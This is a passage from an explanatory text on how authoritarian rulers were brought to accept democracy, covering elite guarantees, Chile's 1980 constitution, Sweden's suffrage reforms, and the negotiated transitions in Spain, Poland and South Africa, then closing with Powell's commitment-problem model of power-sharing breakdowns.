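| Wealth that can leave the country | 80% | 6 | 4.8 |

Dahl adds that the opposition needs security too, and that it has this when suppressing it is hard or risky. Some guarantees for outgoing rulers weaken that security. If the old rulers keep control of the army, for example, they have less to fear from an election, but they can also still crush the winners easily and safely.

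### A party that can win

In *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy* (2017), the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt argues that old elites accepted democracy in Britain because they had a strong conservative party, and fought it in Germany, often violently, because they lacked one.

British Conservatives built up local associations and hired professional organisers. From 1883 they also recruited men and women of all classes through the Primrose League, which mixed politics with teas and outings. When Gladstone's government proposed giving rural householders the vote in 1884, the Conservatives used their majority in the House of Lords to win new constituency boundaries in return for passing the bill. Between 1885 and 1905 they governed for about 17 years.

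German conservatives relied more on landlords, officials and biased electoral rules. In Prussia, by far the largest German state, the few richest taxpayers had as much voting power as the poorest four fifths of voters. Conservatives who expected to do badly without such rules defended them until the empire collapsed in 1918. In the republic that followed, the radical wing of the main conservative party took control of it, and the party joined Hitler's first government in 1933. Ziblatt told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that a stable democracy may need "a strong, constitutionally minded electoral right".

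Britain and Germany were almost equally prosperous, so wealth cannot easily explain the contrast between them. Harvard Magazine's review of the book finds this argument harder to sustain for Western Europe as a whole. The Harvard Gazette (2018) lists Britain, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium as countries with strong conservative parties, and Germany, Spain and Italy as countries with weak ones. Spain and Italy were also poorer than most of the first group. The British Conservatives also built much of their organisation after the 1867 Reform Act, so that organisation can help explain why they accepted later reforms but not why they passed that one.

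### Conceding from strength

Dan Slater and Joseph Wong apply similar reasoning to dictatorships in *The Strength to Concede* (2013). Free elections threaten a ruling party's hold on power only if it expects to lose them. Slater and Wong argue that such a party is most likely to concede when it still has great advantages in money and organisation but has had a clear warning that its support is starting to decline. If it waits, it may face the voters in a weaker position.

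Taiwan is their best example. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, the Kuomintang, which had ruled under martial law since 1949, faced growing demands for reform and a rising Taiwanese nationalist opposition. It lifted martial law in 1987 and gradually opened national offices to election. It won the first direct presidential election in 1996, lost the next in 2000, handed over power peacefully, and won the presidency back in 2008.

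South Korea fits this explanation less well. In April 1987 its military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, defended a constitution that denied voters a direct choice of president, then chose another general, Roh Tae-woo, as his successor. In June, after weeks of mass protest, Roh accepted a direct election. He won it with less than 37 percent of the vote because two opposition leaders split most of the rest. The ruling party's strength may explain why it thought an election was worth the risk, but the protests better explain why it changed course when it did.

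In an essay for Good Authority, a political science website, Slater and Wong say that such regimes could have resisted democracy. They count Indonesia among these regimes, but it is a doubtful case because its dictator, Suharto, resigned in 1998 amid riots and economic collapse. A review of their later book, *From Development to Democracy*, points out that strength is not enough by itself. China and Singapore have strong ruling parties that have not taken the risk of conceding democracy. A ruling party's confidence can also be mistaken, as the Sandinistas' was in Nicaragua in 1990.

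### Constitutions written before the handover

Rulers who doubt they can win elections can try to limit what they would lose by leaving office. Many do this by writing the constitution before they go. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), examined 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them, or 66 percent, the new democracy began under a constitution that a dictatorship had drafted and adopted. After 1950 the share was 70 percent.

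Such a constitution may reserve seats for unelected legislators, let the army run its own affairs or forbid punishment for past acts. But the old rulers now face a commitment problem, because the new government could promise to respect these rules and then abolish them. Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why it often doesn't:

- Changing the rules usually takes a large majority, and the old rulers' allies often have enough seats to block one.
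- A government that ignores one part of the constitution gives other groups reason to fear for their own rights.
- An open breach gives army officers a clear signal to act together, which makes a coup easier to organise.

Chile's constitution of 1980 used nearly all of these methods. Pinochet's government prepared it largely in secret and won a referendum on it under a state of emergency. The government revised the text in 1989, after Pinochet lost a referendum on his own rule. Most accounts treat the revisions as a compromise with the opposition, but Albertus and Menaldo argue that the government controlled the terms.

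The elected president who took office in 1990 could not freely dismiss the heads of the armed forces, and Pinochet commanded the army until 1998. The armed forces received a fixed share of Chile's copper revenue. Nine of the 47 senators were appointed, and together with the elected right they held a Senate majority until 1998.

The electoral system also protected Pinochet's allies. Each district elected two members, and the leading coalition won both seats only if it received more than twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a two-way contest, a coalition with 34 percent of the vote could therefore win as many seats as one with 66 percent. Pinochet's allies had about 34 percent support in many districts. In 1989 they won 34.2 percent of the vote for the lower house and 40 percent of its seats.

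Pinochet died in 2006 without a conviction, although British police had arrested him in London in 1998 at Spain's request. Albertus and Menaldo find a similar pattern across countries. The last dictator before a transition was about 25 percent less likely to suffer exile, prison or death if the old constitution stayed in force.

This result has several weaknesses. A dictator strong enough to impose a constitution might have escaped punishment without one. Albertus and Menaldo control for regime type, but that is only a rough measure of a ruler's strength. Their measure of protection also counts any constitution inherited from a dictatorship, even one that wasn't designed to protect the outgoing rulers, so Romania counts as a protected case although a firing squad shot Ceaușescu in 1989. The data cover only the first year after a ruler leaves office, so they don't measure how long protection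 lasts. A South Korean court sentenced Chun to death in 1996, eight years after he stepped down, though he was not executed.

### Wealth that can leave

Economic elites may need less protection from a constitution if they can move their money. In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that the rich resist democracy when they expect heavy taxes, and that they expect lower taxes when their wealth is easy to move. Owners may move bank deposits abroad if a government taxes them too heavily, but they can't move farmland or mines.

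In the earlier worked example of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy cut a rich person's income from 11 a year to 7.8, because voters set a 40 percent tax. Suppose capital could earn 90 percent as much abroad. Voters could then tax it at no more than 10 percent without driving it out of the country, and the rich person would have 10.2. Democracy would cost the rich person 0.8 a year instead of 3.2, so even fairly cheap repression might not be worth it.

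But the same change makes the vote less valuable to the poor. Each poor person's income under democracy would fall from 1.8 to 1.2, less than the 1.5 they would get from a revolt in the example. A revolt would probably bring them less too, since the rich could move some of their capital abroad before it succeeded. Mobile wealth makes the rich more willing to concede but gives the poor less reason to be satisfied with the concession.

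The evidence for Boix's argument is mixed. Haggard and Kaufman found many transitions in very unequal countries, where the rich should have had most to fear. In a later study of British MPs, Boix, Basu and their colleagues found that inequality in a constituency mattered more than the division between land and industry. This supports the idea that the rich feared redistribution, but gives less support to the idea that industrialists feared it less because they could move their wealth. The comparison is an imperfect test of the second idea, though, because factories are also hard to move.

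### Sweden, 1907 to 1921

Sweden's Conservatives had both a party that could compete in elections and rules that protected it. At the start of the twentieth century, voters elected the lower house of parliament directly, but a property and income test excluded most men. County and city councils chose the upper house. In council elections, richer people had more votes, up to 5,000 each, and in one district in ten, three or four people could outvote everyone else. Members of the upper house had to be wealthy, and they repeatedly blocked bills to give more people the vote.

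By 1905 the Liberals and Social Democrats had a majority in the lower house. Arvid Lindman, the Conservative prime minister from 1906, was an industrialist who sat on the boards of iron-mining companies. He concluded that his party could not block reform forever and would do better to write the reform itself. Parliament approved his plan in 1907 and, as the constitution required, confirmed it after the next election, in 1909.

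| | Before 1909 | After the 1909 reform | After the reforms of 1918–1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could vote for the lower house | Men who met a property or income test | Most men aged 24 or over | Most men and women aged 23 or over |
| How votes became seats | Majority voting | Proportional representation | Proportional representation |
| Most votes one person could have in council elections | 5,000 | 40 | 1 |

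The 1909 reform doubled the electorate for the lower house from about 500,000 to a million. It still excluded men who had not paid their taxes or done their military service, who were bankrupt, or who lived on poor relief.

In return, the Conservatives got proportional representation, which gives each party roughly the same share of seats as of votes. If ten districts each elected one member by majority vote, and the Conservatives had 30 percent of the vote in every district against a single opponent's 70 percent, they would win no seats. With the same votes, they would win three of the ten seats under proportional representation.

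The upper house gave them a stronger guarantee. Lindman's plan lowered the wealth requirement for members, but the rich could still cast up to 40 votes each for the councils that chose those members. A minority in the country could therefore keep a veto. King Gustav V also backed the plan, which left his powers intact and came with a 25 percent increase in his budget.

With these protections in place, two main disputes remained in 1918, over unequal votes in local elections and the exclusion of women from voting. Food shortages had caused riots the year before, and the Conservatives had fallen to 57 of the 230 seats in the lower house. A new government of Liberals and Social Democrats, under the Liberal Nils Edén, proposed equal votes in local elections and votes for women, but the upper house rejected the proposals. In November, revolution in Germany drove out the Kaiser. Radicals in Sweden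 demanded an end to the monarchy and the upper house, and the Conservatives gave way within weeks.

The guarantees of 1909 made a partial concession safe, but the Conservatives accepted political equality only under pressure from a revolution in a neighbouring country, which fits Aidt and Jensen's findings. Proportional representation may have made this second concession easier to accept, because the party held a quarter of the lower house even after a heavy defeat. The upper house also survived until 1970. By then the Social Democrats had held a majority in it for many years, and its slow turnover had helped keep them in office.

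### The price of protection

The people harmed by these guarantees were mostly those who had been excluded before. Swedish women first voted for parliament in 1921, although women in neighbouring Finland had gained that right in 1906. Landowners also kept much of their power in the countryside. Albertus and Menaldo cite a study of small Swedish communities where residents made decisions at open meetings, which local elites could dominate. These communities spent 40 to 60 percent less on welfare than places with elected councils and competing parties. The local elites kept their influence until at least the late 1930s.

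Albertus and Menaldo also compare democracies under inherited constitutions with other democracies and with dictatorships. They follow each country over time and adjust for income, population and other differences.

| Outcome under an inherited constitution | Compared with other democracies | Compared with dictatorships |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults with the right to vote | 3.6 points lower | 3.5 points higher |
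| Government consumption, as a share of GDP | 1.8 points lower | 0.9 points lower |
| Spending on education, health and housing, as a share of GDP | 0.5 points lower | No clear difference |
| Taxes on income, profits and capital gains, as a share of GDP | 0.6 points lower | 0.4 points lower |

On these figures, people under inherited constitutions had more political rights than under dictatorship, but gained little or no redistribution. The comparison with other democracies is more reliable, because the comparison with dictatorship changes when Albertus and Menaldo account for the kind of dictatorship that came before. The gain in voting rights then shrinks to 1.7 points and could be zero, while government consumption is higher than under dictatorship rather than lower. Influence over policy still reaches a wider range of groups than it did under dictatorship.

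According to Albertus and Menaldo, income inequality in Chile was higher a decade after the return to democracy than when Pinochet left office, though growth and targeted benefits reduced poverty. They blame the constitution for much of the increase in inequality, but trade policy and falling demand for unskilled workers also widened the income gap.

Defenders of such guarantees can reply that a fairer democracy was often not available. Outgoing rulers could usually impose a constitution because they were still strong, so they could also have stayed in power. For Chileans in 1988, the realistic alternative to a democracy with appointed senators may have been more years of Pinochet. If so, the comparison with other democracies overstates the harm the guarantees did, because many of those countries had weaker outgoing rulers.

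This reply is plausible for guarantees in general, but it doesn't justify every guarantee. Rulers have reason to demand more than the minimum they would accept, whether they impose their terms or negotiate them, as rulers did in South Africa and Poland. Chile's constitution protected the positions of Pinochet's fellow junta members, which may have made it easier for them to accept his defeat in 1988. Nothing in the record shows that they also needed an electoral system that favoured the right.

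Protections that help bring about a peaceful transfer of power can remain long after the danger has passed. Chile's right agreed to abolish the appointed senators only in 2005, partly because centre-left presidents had begun to influence who filled the seats. The electoral system lasted until 2015. The 1980 constitution, heavily amended, is still in force because voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

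## How did negotiated transitions avoid violence?

Pinochet's government wrote most of Chile's guarantees without its opponents. In Spain, Poland and South Africa, rulers had to get their opponents to agree to the terms, even though some people on both sides would rather have fought. The standard account of how such talks succeed comes from a research project on the end of dictatorships in Latin America and southern Europe. O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) set out the project's conclusions in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*, and Przeworski developed a more formal version of the account.

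### Four groups instead of two

The account divides both the regime and the opposition into two groups. Hard-liners in the regime want to keep the dictatorship, by force if necessary. Reformers, whom O'Donnell and Schmitter call soft-liners, think it has to open up. In the opposition, moderates will accept a compromise that leaves the old rulers safe, while radicals will not. Przeworski's early essay *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* separates the groups by their attitude to risk. Hard-liners and radicals will gamble on winning everything, whereas reformers and moderates will give something up to avoid the worst outcome.

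O'Donnell and Schmitter argue that every transition begins with a split in the regime, and that opponents alone cannot force out rulers who stay united and are willing to use repression. Przeworski points out that a reformer who breaks with the regime before enough colleagues do will probably be punished, but one who holds back while the others succeed also ends up on the losing side. Reformers therefore watch for a signal that others are about to move, such as a dictator's approaching death, an economic crisis or mass unrest.

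Reformers and moderates must each choose a partner. The ranking below follows one Przeworski later used in *Democracy and the Market* (1991).

| Reformers side with | Moderates side with | Result | Reformers' ranking | Moderates' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-liners | Reformers | Dictatorship with some concessions | Best | Third |
| Moderates | Reformers | Democracy with guarantees for the old rulers | Second | Second |
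| Hard-liners | Radicals | Dictatorship without concessions | Third | Worst |
| Moderates | Radicals | Democracy without guarantees | Worst | Best |

With these preferences there is no deal, because reformers do better with the hard-liners whatever the moderates choose. The reformers may change their minds if they come to believe that they could win votes in a democracy, or if they come to fear the hard-liners. O'Donnell and Schmitter note that a coup to stop an opening would have to overthrow the reformers as well as crush the opposition. Either change can make democracy with guarantees the reformers' first choice.

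Once the reformers have broken with the hard-liners, the moderates may be tempted to join the radicals and refuse to give any guarantees. They have reason not to while the reformers can still go back to the hard-liners, because a renewed alliance between those two groups would be the moderates' worst outcome. After the reformers lose that option, the moderates need some other reason to keep the guarantees.

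Both negotiators also have to control their own side. Linz and Stepan set two conditions for this kind of bargain in *The Implications of Prior Regime Type for Transition Paths and Consolidation Tasks*. Reformers need enough independence within the regime to negotiate over a long period, and moderates need an organisation with its own power and followers. A general who cannot stop a coup or a union leader who cannot end a strike has nothing to offer the other side. Yet each also needs the extremists as a threat, because a regime has little reason to make concessions to moderates who have nobody dangerous behind them.

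O'Donnell and Schmitter therefore advise the opposition to widen its protests when a coup seems close, instead of calling them off, because a broad opposition is riskier for hard-liners to repress. But if protesters threaten the army's chain of command, the country's borders or private property, even reformers may decide that repression is safer. They admit that the opposition can find this limit only through good political judgement.

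The parties usually bargain over rules. Przeworski argues that nobody in a democracy can promise a particular policy, such as keeping the top rate of tax below 53 percent, because the next majority may change it. But the parties can agree on an electoral system or a second chamber that makes some policies less likely. During Sweden's reform, the conservative bishop Gottfrid Billing said he preferred a wide suffrage with strong guarantees to a narrow one with weak guarantees.

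Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, doubts that this is enough. He models the regime and the opposition as players who each choose compromise or confrontation. If they choose only once, compromise is stable only when both prefer it to ruling alone, so a lasting democracy would need convinced democrats on both sides. Repeated choices make compromise easier, since each side can respond to a breach with confrontation, but Hermansson thinks both sides must still prefer democracy and be ready to defend it by force.

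### Spain, 1976 to 1978

Francisco Franco, who had ruled Spain since winning a civil war in 1939, died in November 1975. The new head of state, King Juan Carlos, made Adolfo Suárez prime minister the following July. Suárez had built his career in Franco's official political movement, so he could talk to the regime's officials as one of them.

Suárez's Law for Political Reform created a parliament that all adults would elect. He followed Franco's procedure for changing the basic laws, so officers who had sworn to uphold those laws had no legal reason to resist. On 18 November 1976, Franco's parliament passed the law by 425 votes to 59, in effect abolishing itself. In December, 94 percent of voters approved it in a referendum. Many of the old members hoped for places in the new parliament, and the election rules favoured conservative rural provinces. In June 1977, Suárez's party won 34 percent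 of the vote and 47 percent of the seats in the lower house.

Spain's opposition had wanted a clean break under a provisional government. The hardest problem in the transition was the Communist Party, which many officers regarded as the enemy they had beaten in the civil war. In January 1977, right-wing gunmen murdered five people at a Madrid law office linked to the Communists. The party kept the huge funeral peaceful, which showed that it could control its supporters under extreme provocation. Prime Minister Adolfo Suárez legalised the party in April, although senior generals believed he had promised not to, and the navy minister resigned in protest. The Communists then accepted the monarchy and the national flag.

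Two agreements followed the election. One was an amnesty law of October 1977, which freed opponents of the regime, including some who had killed, and protected officials who had violated people's rights. The lower house passed it by 296 votes to 2. The Communist leader, Santiago Carrillo, urged people not to revisit the past.

Later that month the main parties signed the Moncloa Pacts. Prices were rising by about 26 percent a year. The left agreed to cap wage rises based on expected rather than past inflation, and in return the government promised tax reform, more social spending and wider civil liberties. Inflation fell to about 16 percent in 1978, although unemployment kept rising. O'Donnell and Schmitter call the results partial and controversial.

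In December 1978, almost nine in ten Spanish voters approved a constitution that the parties had written together. The right called the process a negotiated reform, and the left called it a negotiated break.

Spain avoided another civil war, but not all violence. The Basque separatist group ETA killed about 90 people in 1980 alone. Suárez had divided the hard-liners without winning them over, and in February 1981 officers seized parliament at gunpoint. The coup failed after the king ordered commanders to stay loyal. The Socialists took office peacefully after winning the 1982 election.

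Spain's amnesty was easier to accept because the worst repression had taken place decades earlier. O'Donnell and Schmitter argue that where atrocities are recent and extensive, as in Argentina, trials are the least bad choice despite the risk of a coup. The amnesty also did lasting harm to people whom Franco's police had tortured, because courts have since cited it when refusing to try those responsible.

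### Poland, 1989

Poland's rulers had tried repression first. In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law to suppress Solidarity, an independent trade union with about ten million members, but the union survived underground. Jaruzelski's government could not fix the economy, and strikes broke out again in the spring and summer of 1988.

At the end of August the interior minister met Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, who then helped to end the strikes. In January 1989 the Communist Party's central committee resisted the plan to legalise the union. It gave way after Jaruzelski and three colleagues, including the ministers in charge of the army and the police, threatened to resign. The leaders on each side had shown the other that they could get their own side to cooperate.

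The Round Table talks ran from 6 February to 5 April. The government agreed to legalise Solidarity and to hold a free election for a new upper house of 100 seats. Parliament would elect a powerful president, and both sides expected this to be Jaruzelski. The agreement divided the seats in the more important lower house in advance.

| Group in the lower house | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 173 | 38% |
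| Its allies, the peasant party and the Democratic Party | 103 | 22% |
| Small Catholic groups close to the government | 23 | 5% |
| Open to candidates from outside these groups | 161 | 35% |

The first round of voting was on 4 June. By the end of the second, Solidarity had won all 161 open seats in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the upper house. Thirty-five leading figures of the government camp ran unopposed but needed the support of half the voters. Enough voters crossed out their names that 33 lost, including the prime minister.

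Solidarity kept to the deal after this victory. It agreed to change the rules so that the government camp could fill the 33 seats, and in July several of its members spoiled their ballots or stayed away, which let Jaruzelski win the presidency by one vote.

The plan failed when the Communists' two allied parties changed sides. The Communists had reserved 65 percent of the lower house for their side but only 38 percent for themselves, so they needed their allies for a majority. The allied parties had followed them for four decades because the Communists could reward and punish them, but after June the alliance looked like a liability. Their defection gave Solidarity and its new partners 264 of the 460 seats, and in August parliament made Tadeusz Mazowiecki, an adviser to Solidarity, prime minister.

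The Communists had therefore expected a much better result, which is the kind of mistake Treisman describes. But their other guarantees helped make defeat tolerable. Jaruzelski was president, and Communists at first kept the ministries that controlled the army and the police. They also had little chance of reversing the result, since Gorbachev was unwilling to send Soviet troops to rescue them. Hermansson suggests that communist rule in the region gave way when both sides, who had once thought the regime would win an open fight, came to think it would lose.

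### South Africa, 1990 to 1994

On 2 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white rule. Nelson Mandela left prison nine days later, after 27 years. In August the ANC suspended its armed struggle.

Political violence continued during South Africa's talks, killing about 14,000 people between 1990 and the election of April 1994. Much of the fighting was between supporters of the ANC and supporters of Inkatha, a Zulu nationalist party that had received secret government money. Some members of the security forces helped to inflame the fighting. South Africa's transition was peaceful only in the sense that the negotiators avoided a war for control of the state.

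Formal talks opened in December 1991. De Klerk faced a challenge from whites who opposed them, and in March 1992 he asked white voters to approve the talks. About 69 percent did, which made it difficult for hard-liners to claim that they spoke for white South Africa. In May the talks stalled over how large a majority the new constitution should require. After Inkatha supporters killed 45 people in the township of Boipatong in June, the ANC withdrew and organised strikes and marches. In September soldiers in Ciskei, one of the territories the government had set aside for black people, shot dead 28 marchers.

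That month Mandela and de Klerk agreed on a way back to talks, and the government accepted that an elected assembly would write the final constitution. The ANC soon made a large concession too, which was proposed by Joe Slovo, the chairman of the South African Communist Party. Slovo argued that the ANC had not defeated the government and could not expect it to surrender. He suggested "sunset clauses", which would make the ANC share power for a fixed number of years and protect the jobs or pensions of existing officials. Because Slovo was one of the government's most hated opponents, radicals could not easily dismiss the proposal as a betrayal.

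In April 1993 a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, a Communist leader who was very popular with young black people. Mandela appealed for calm on national television, and the ANC channelled the anger into mass protests and a demand for an election date. The negotiators soon chose 27 April 1994. The ANC had raised the pressure while keeping it within limits, much as O'Donnell and Schmitter advise.

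The parties agreed on an interim constitution in November 1993.

| Question | What the interim constitution provided |
|---|---|
| Who would govern? | Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the lower house could claim a share of cabinet posts, until 1999 |
| Could the minority block decisions? | No, although the cabinet was supposed to seek agreement |
| Who would write the final constitution? | The new parliament, by a two-thirds majority |
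| What limited its choices? | 34 agreed principles, which a new Constitutional Court would enforce |
| What protected the old order? | Property rights, safeguards for officials and a promise of amnesty |

De Klerk's National Party had wanted permanent power sharing and a veto. It got neither, but the ANC agreed to govern in coalition for five years, even though it was likely to win a majority and would not need partners. The last serious military threat receded in March 1994, when an armed intervention by white extremists in the territory of Bophuthatswana ended in humiliation. Constand Viljoen, a former head of the armed forces who could have led a rebellion, instead entered the election with a new party. Inkatha agreed to take part only a week before the vote.

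The ANC won 63 percent of the vote in 1994 and the National Party 20 percent. Mandela became president, with de Klerk as one of two deputies. The National Party left the government in 1996, three years before it had to, after parliament had adopted a final constitution that did not require a coalition. The country stayed at peace. The temporary guarantee of a place in government had lasted long enough for whites to see that a government elected by the majority would not take their property or use violence against them.

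### Why business wanted talks

The four-group model explains how reformers and moderates can reach a deal, but not why reformers emerge in a regime that has held together for decades. In *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), the political scientist Elisabeth Wood looks for an economic explanation. She studied South Africa and El Salvador using interviews with both sides and statistics on investment and growth.

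Employers in both countries had depended on the state to control workers. In South Africa, as Wood describes, the government restricted where black people could live and work, and supplied mines and farms with tightly regulated migrant labour. Landowners in El Salvador relied on soldiers and police to keep coffee workers' wages low and stop them from organising. Democracy threatened these elites with more than higher taxes, because a government elected by workers would probably stop enforcing these labour controls.

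In *An Insurgent Path to Democracy*, an article on the same two countries, Wood argues that sustained revolt by poor and working-class people changed what the elites needed. In South Africa, strikes and township uprisings made business less profitable and the future harder to predict. Foreign banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and that September a group of leading businessmen flew to Zambia to meet the exiled ANC. Manufacturers needed skilled, settled workers more than police control, and they came to see a negotiated democracy that protected property as better than endless unrest.

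In El Salvador, a guerrilla war that began around 1980 drove many landowners out of the countryside. Money from Salvadorans who had fled to the United States helped trade and services grow, and wealthy families moved into those businesses, which left them with less use for forced discipline on coffee estates. Alfredo Cristiani, a businessman from the main right-wing party, became president in 1989. A large guerrilla offensive that November failed to take the capital but showed that the army could not win either, and the two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992.

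In Dahl's terms, revolt made suppression a worse option for rulers, and economic change made toleration a better one. Business leaders then pressed the state to compromise, which strengthened reformers against hard-liners. Wood's account thus partly reverses the order that O'Donnell and Schmitter describe, in which mass mobilisation mostly follows a split among the rulers. Mobilisation also created opponents with enough authority to sign a deal. Poland fits this pattern, since its government opened talks after strikes it could not end by itself.

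Wood's account explains why elites became willing to negotiate better than it explains when they did. South African businessmen met the ANC more than four years before Mandela's release. In the meantime, P. W. Botha, de Klerk's stubborn predecessor, had a stroke and lost office, and the decline of Soviet power made the ANC seem less dangerous to whites. Foreign sanctions also hurt business, though they were partly a response to the revolt. El Salvador reached its bargain only after a war that killed about 75,000 people, so it shows how leverage can get rulers to negotiate, but not how to avoid violence.

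### China and Romania in 1989

In 1989, the Chinese and Romanian governments used force after refusing the kind of bargain that Poland's rulers made. Chinese troops fired on crowds in Beijing during the night of 3 June, hours before Poles began to vote. They killed at least several hundred people, and some estimates run to thousands. In December, Romanian forces fired on protesters in Timișoara.

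Zhao Ziyang, the general secretary of China's Communist Party, was a possible reformer. He wanted to talk with the students to calm the protests they had begun in April. But Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader, controlled the army and sided with those who wanted martial law. Deng reportedly pointed to Poland as proof that concessions only strengthen a government's opponents. Zhao refused to support martial law, lost his post and spent the rest of his life under house arrest. He could not gain leverage by threatening to resign, as Jaruzelski could, because Deng did not need him the way the Polish party needed Jaruzelski.

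The students could not have kept their side of a bargain either. Their organisations were only a few weeks old. When the prime minister, Li Peng, met some of them on 18 May, Wu'er Kaixi, one of their leaders, said that if a single hunger striker refused to leave Tiananmen Square, thousands would stay too. In late May some leaders tried to arrange a withdrawal, but others overruled them.

In Romania there was hardly anyone to negotiate with. Linz and Stepan argue that a four-sided bargain is impossible in a highly personal dictatorship, where officials have power only through their tie to the ruler and the opposition cannot organise. Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had made his wife deputy prime minister, came close to this description. When six veteran Communists criticised him in an open letter in March 1989, he put them under house arrest. The army abandoned him in December, and he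 fled on the 22nd, the day after a crowd booed him at a televised rally. More than 1,000 people died, most of them in the confused fighting after his escape.

| | Poland | China | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers in the regime | In charge, with control of the army | Present, but without the army | None with any power |
| Opposition | A union with nine years' experience, and a strong Catholic Church | New student and worker groups | A few isolated dissidents |
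| Outside support for the regime | Depended on Soviet backing, which had gone | Did not depend on Soviet troops | Did not depend on Soviet troops |
| Result | Negotiation | The army obeyed, and the party kept power | The army changed sides, and the ruler fell |

Three countries are too few to show which difference mattered most, but the chances of winning a fight probably mattered a lot. *The emergence of pacts* argues that negotiators reach agreement more often when one side is visibly stronger, but not by too much. Deng had good reason to think the gap in strength was very large in China, and the party has ruled ever since. Ceaușescu mistakenly believed the gap was very large in Romania too.

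A wider comparison supports the importance of organised opponents. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* (Iakovlev, 2022) covers 45 attempts since 1974 to negotiate a way out of dictatorship. Democracy followed in 29, while nine sets of talks collapsed and seven produced a deal but no democracy. All 16 negotiations that included a trade union led to democracy. Iakovlev reasons that a union can threaten and promise more convincingly than a loose protest movement because it can call a strike and end one. The Catholic Church, by contrast, joined negotiations in Congo and Ivory Coast that failed.

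Unions may not deserve all the credit, because a union strong enough to take part had already survived the dictatorship, which may mean that the rulers were weaker or more tolerant to begin with. Iakovlev raises the same doubt about pacts in general, since the strong organisations that make a pact possible might have brought democracy without one. Czechoslovakia's Communists gave up power within weeks of the first mass protests in November 1989, with very little negotiation and almost no bloodshed. Linz and Stepan also note that only three of the eight routes back to democracy in an earlier study by Stepan involved pacts.

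### Who the pacts left out

Negotiators keep a deal manageable by limiting who takes part and what they discuss. The best-known criticism of this practice comes from the political scientist Terry Karl, whose *Petroleum and Political Pacts* (1981) uses Venezuela as the main example.

Venezuela's military dictator, Marcos Pérez Jiménez, fled in January 1958. In October three parties, Acción Democrática, COPEI and Unión Republicana Democrática, signed the Pact of Punto Fijo. They promised to respect the result of the coming election, to govern together and to follow a common programme. They left out the Communists, who had helped bring down the dictatorship. Related agreements reassured employers, the Church and the army.

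The pact helped a fragile democracy survive several attempted coups. It also removed many questions about wealth and property from politics before anyone had voted. In Karl's view, the party leaders secured stability by demobilising the people who stood to gain most from change. Some of those outside the deal, including Communists and other leftists, fought a failed guerrilla war in the 1960s.

The state's oil income paid for much of the compromise. As long as it grew, the parties could offer something to business and workers without taking much from either. *Rearranging the Deck Chairs on the Titanic*, a later essay on the decline of Venezuelan democracy, warns that other countries could not copy the arrangement because it depended on this income. Oil prices fell in the 1980s. In February 1989 riots broke out over higher fares and prices, and security forces killed hundreds of people. Hugo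 Chávez, an officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency in 1998 by attacking the old parties, then dismantled the system they had built.

O'Donnell and Schmitter concede much of this criticism. They write that party leaders who are sure of a share of power grow complacent and corrupt, and eventually lose touch with the followers whose restraint made the pact work. But they think the alternative was usually worse. Apart from Costa Rica, every Latin American democracy that began without a pact had fallen to authoritarian rule at some point by the time they wrote, with at least as much harm to society. One essay in *Estudios sobre el Pacto de Puntofijo* (Brewer-Carías and Ruan Santos, 2024), a collection by Venezuelan scholars, treats the pact as the starting point of Venezuela's constitutional democracy. Przeworski defends the priorities of those years more bluntly in *Democratization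 Revisited*: "We were concerned first and foremost about stopping the killing."

Later events have weakened the regional comparison. In 1986 O'Donnell and Schmitter thought that Argentina's democracy, which had no pact, had poorer prospects than the new democracies of southern Europe. Argentina's has since survived severe economic crises, while Venezuela's, which began with a pact, has collapsed. But Peru, which also had no pact, lost its democracy for a time when its president closed congress in 1992. The defence of pacts is most convincing where a pact ends a real danger of war or dictatorship, and much less so once that danger has gone.

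A time limit can help, as it did in South Africa, but only if the parties let the arrangement end. In 1958, Venezuela's parties promised a coalition that formally covered a single presidential term, but Acción Democrática and COPEI went on sharing out judgeships and other public posts for decades.

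## Why do some power-sharing bargains end in violence?

Venezuela's pact lasted about four decades, but other bargains have failed within two years. Angola's government and its main rebel movement signed a peace agreement in May 1991 and were back at war 17 months later. Rwanda's government and rebels agreed in August 1993 to share the cabinet and merge their armies, but hard-liners on the government side began a genocide the following April. Negotiators in both countries had settled who would get what, but much of the danger came afterwards, because carrying out the terms would change which side was stronger.

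### Fighting before the balance shifts

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) argues that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know all the facts. The side that expects to weaken may fight while its odds are still good, because it cannot trust the other side to treat it well later.

Suppose a declining group and a rising group must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, which they value equally. Whoever wins a fight keeps everything from then on. A fight in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The declining group would win with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second.

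If it fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 1.5. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period, even if the rising group gives up the whole prize. In the second period, the rising group needs to offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2.

| | Chance of winning falls to 0.3 | Chance of winning falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
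| Value of fighting now | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Most it can get by waiting | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| What the declining group does | Fights | Waits |

If *p*<sub>1</sub> is its chance of winning now and *p*<sub>2</sub> its chance later, the declining group fights when

2*p*<sub>1</sub> > 1 + *p*<sub>2</sub>.

The cost of fighting drops out because it lowers the value of both choices equally.

Both groups would do better than this if the rising group gave up the whole prize now and 0.55 of it later. The declining group would get 1.55 instead of 1.5, and the rising group 0.45 instead of 0.3. But once the rising group is strong, it can expect 0.6 from a fight, so it will not settle for 0.45. The declining group can foresee this, so it has no reason to accept the offer.

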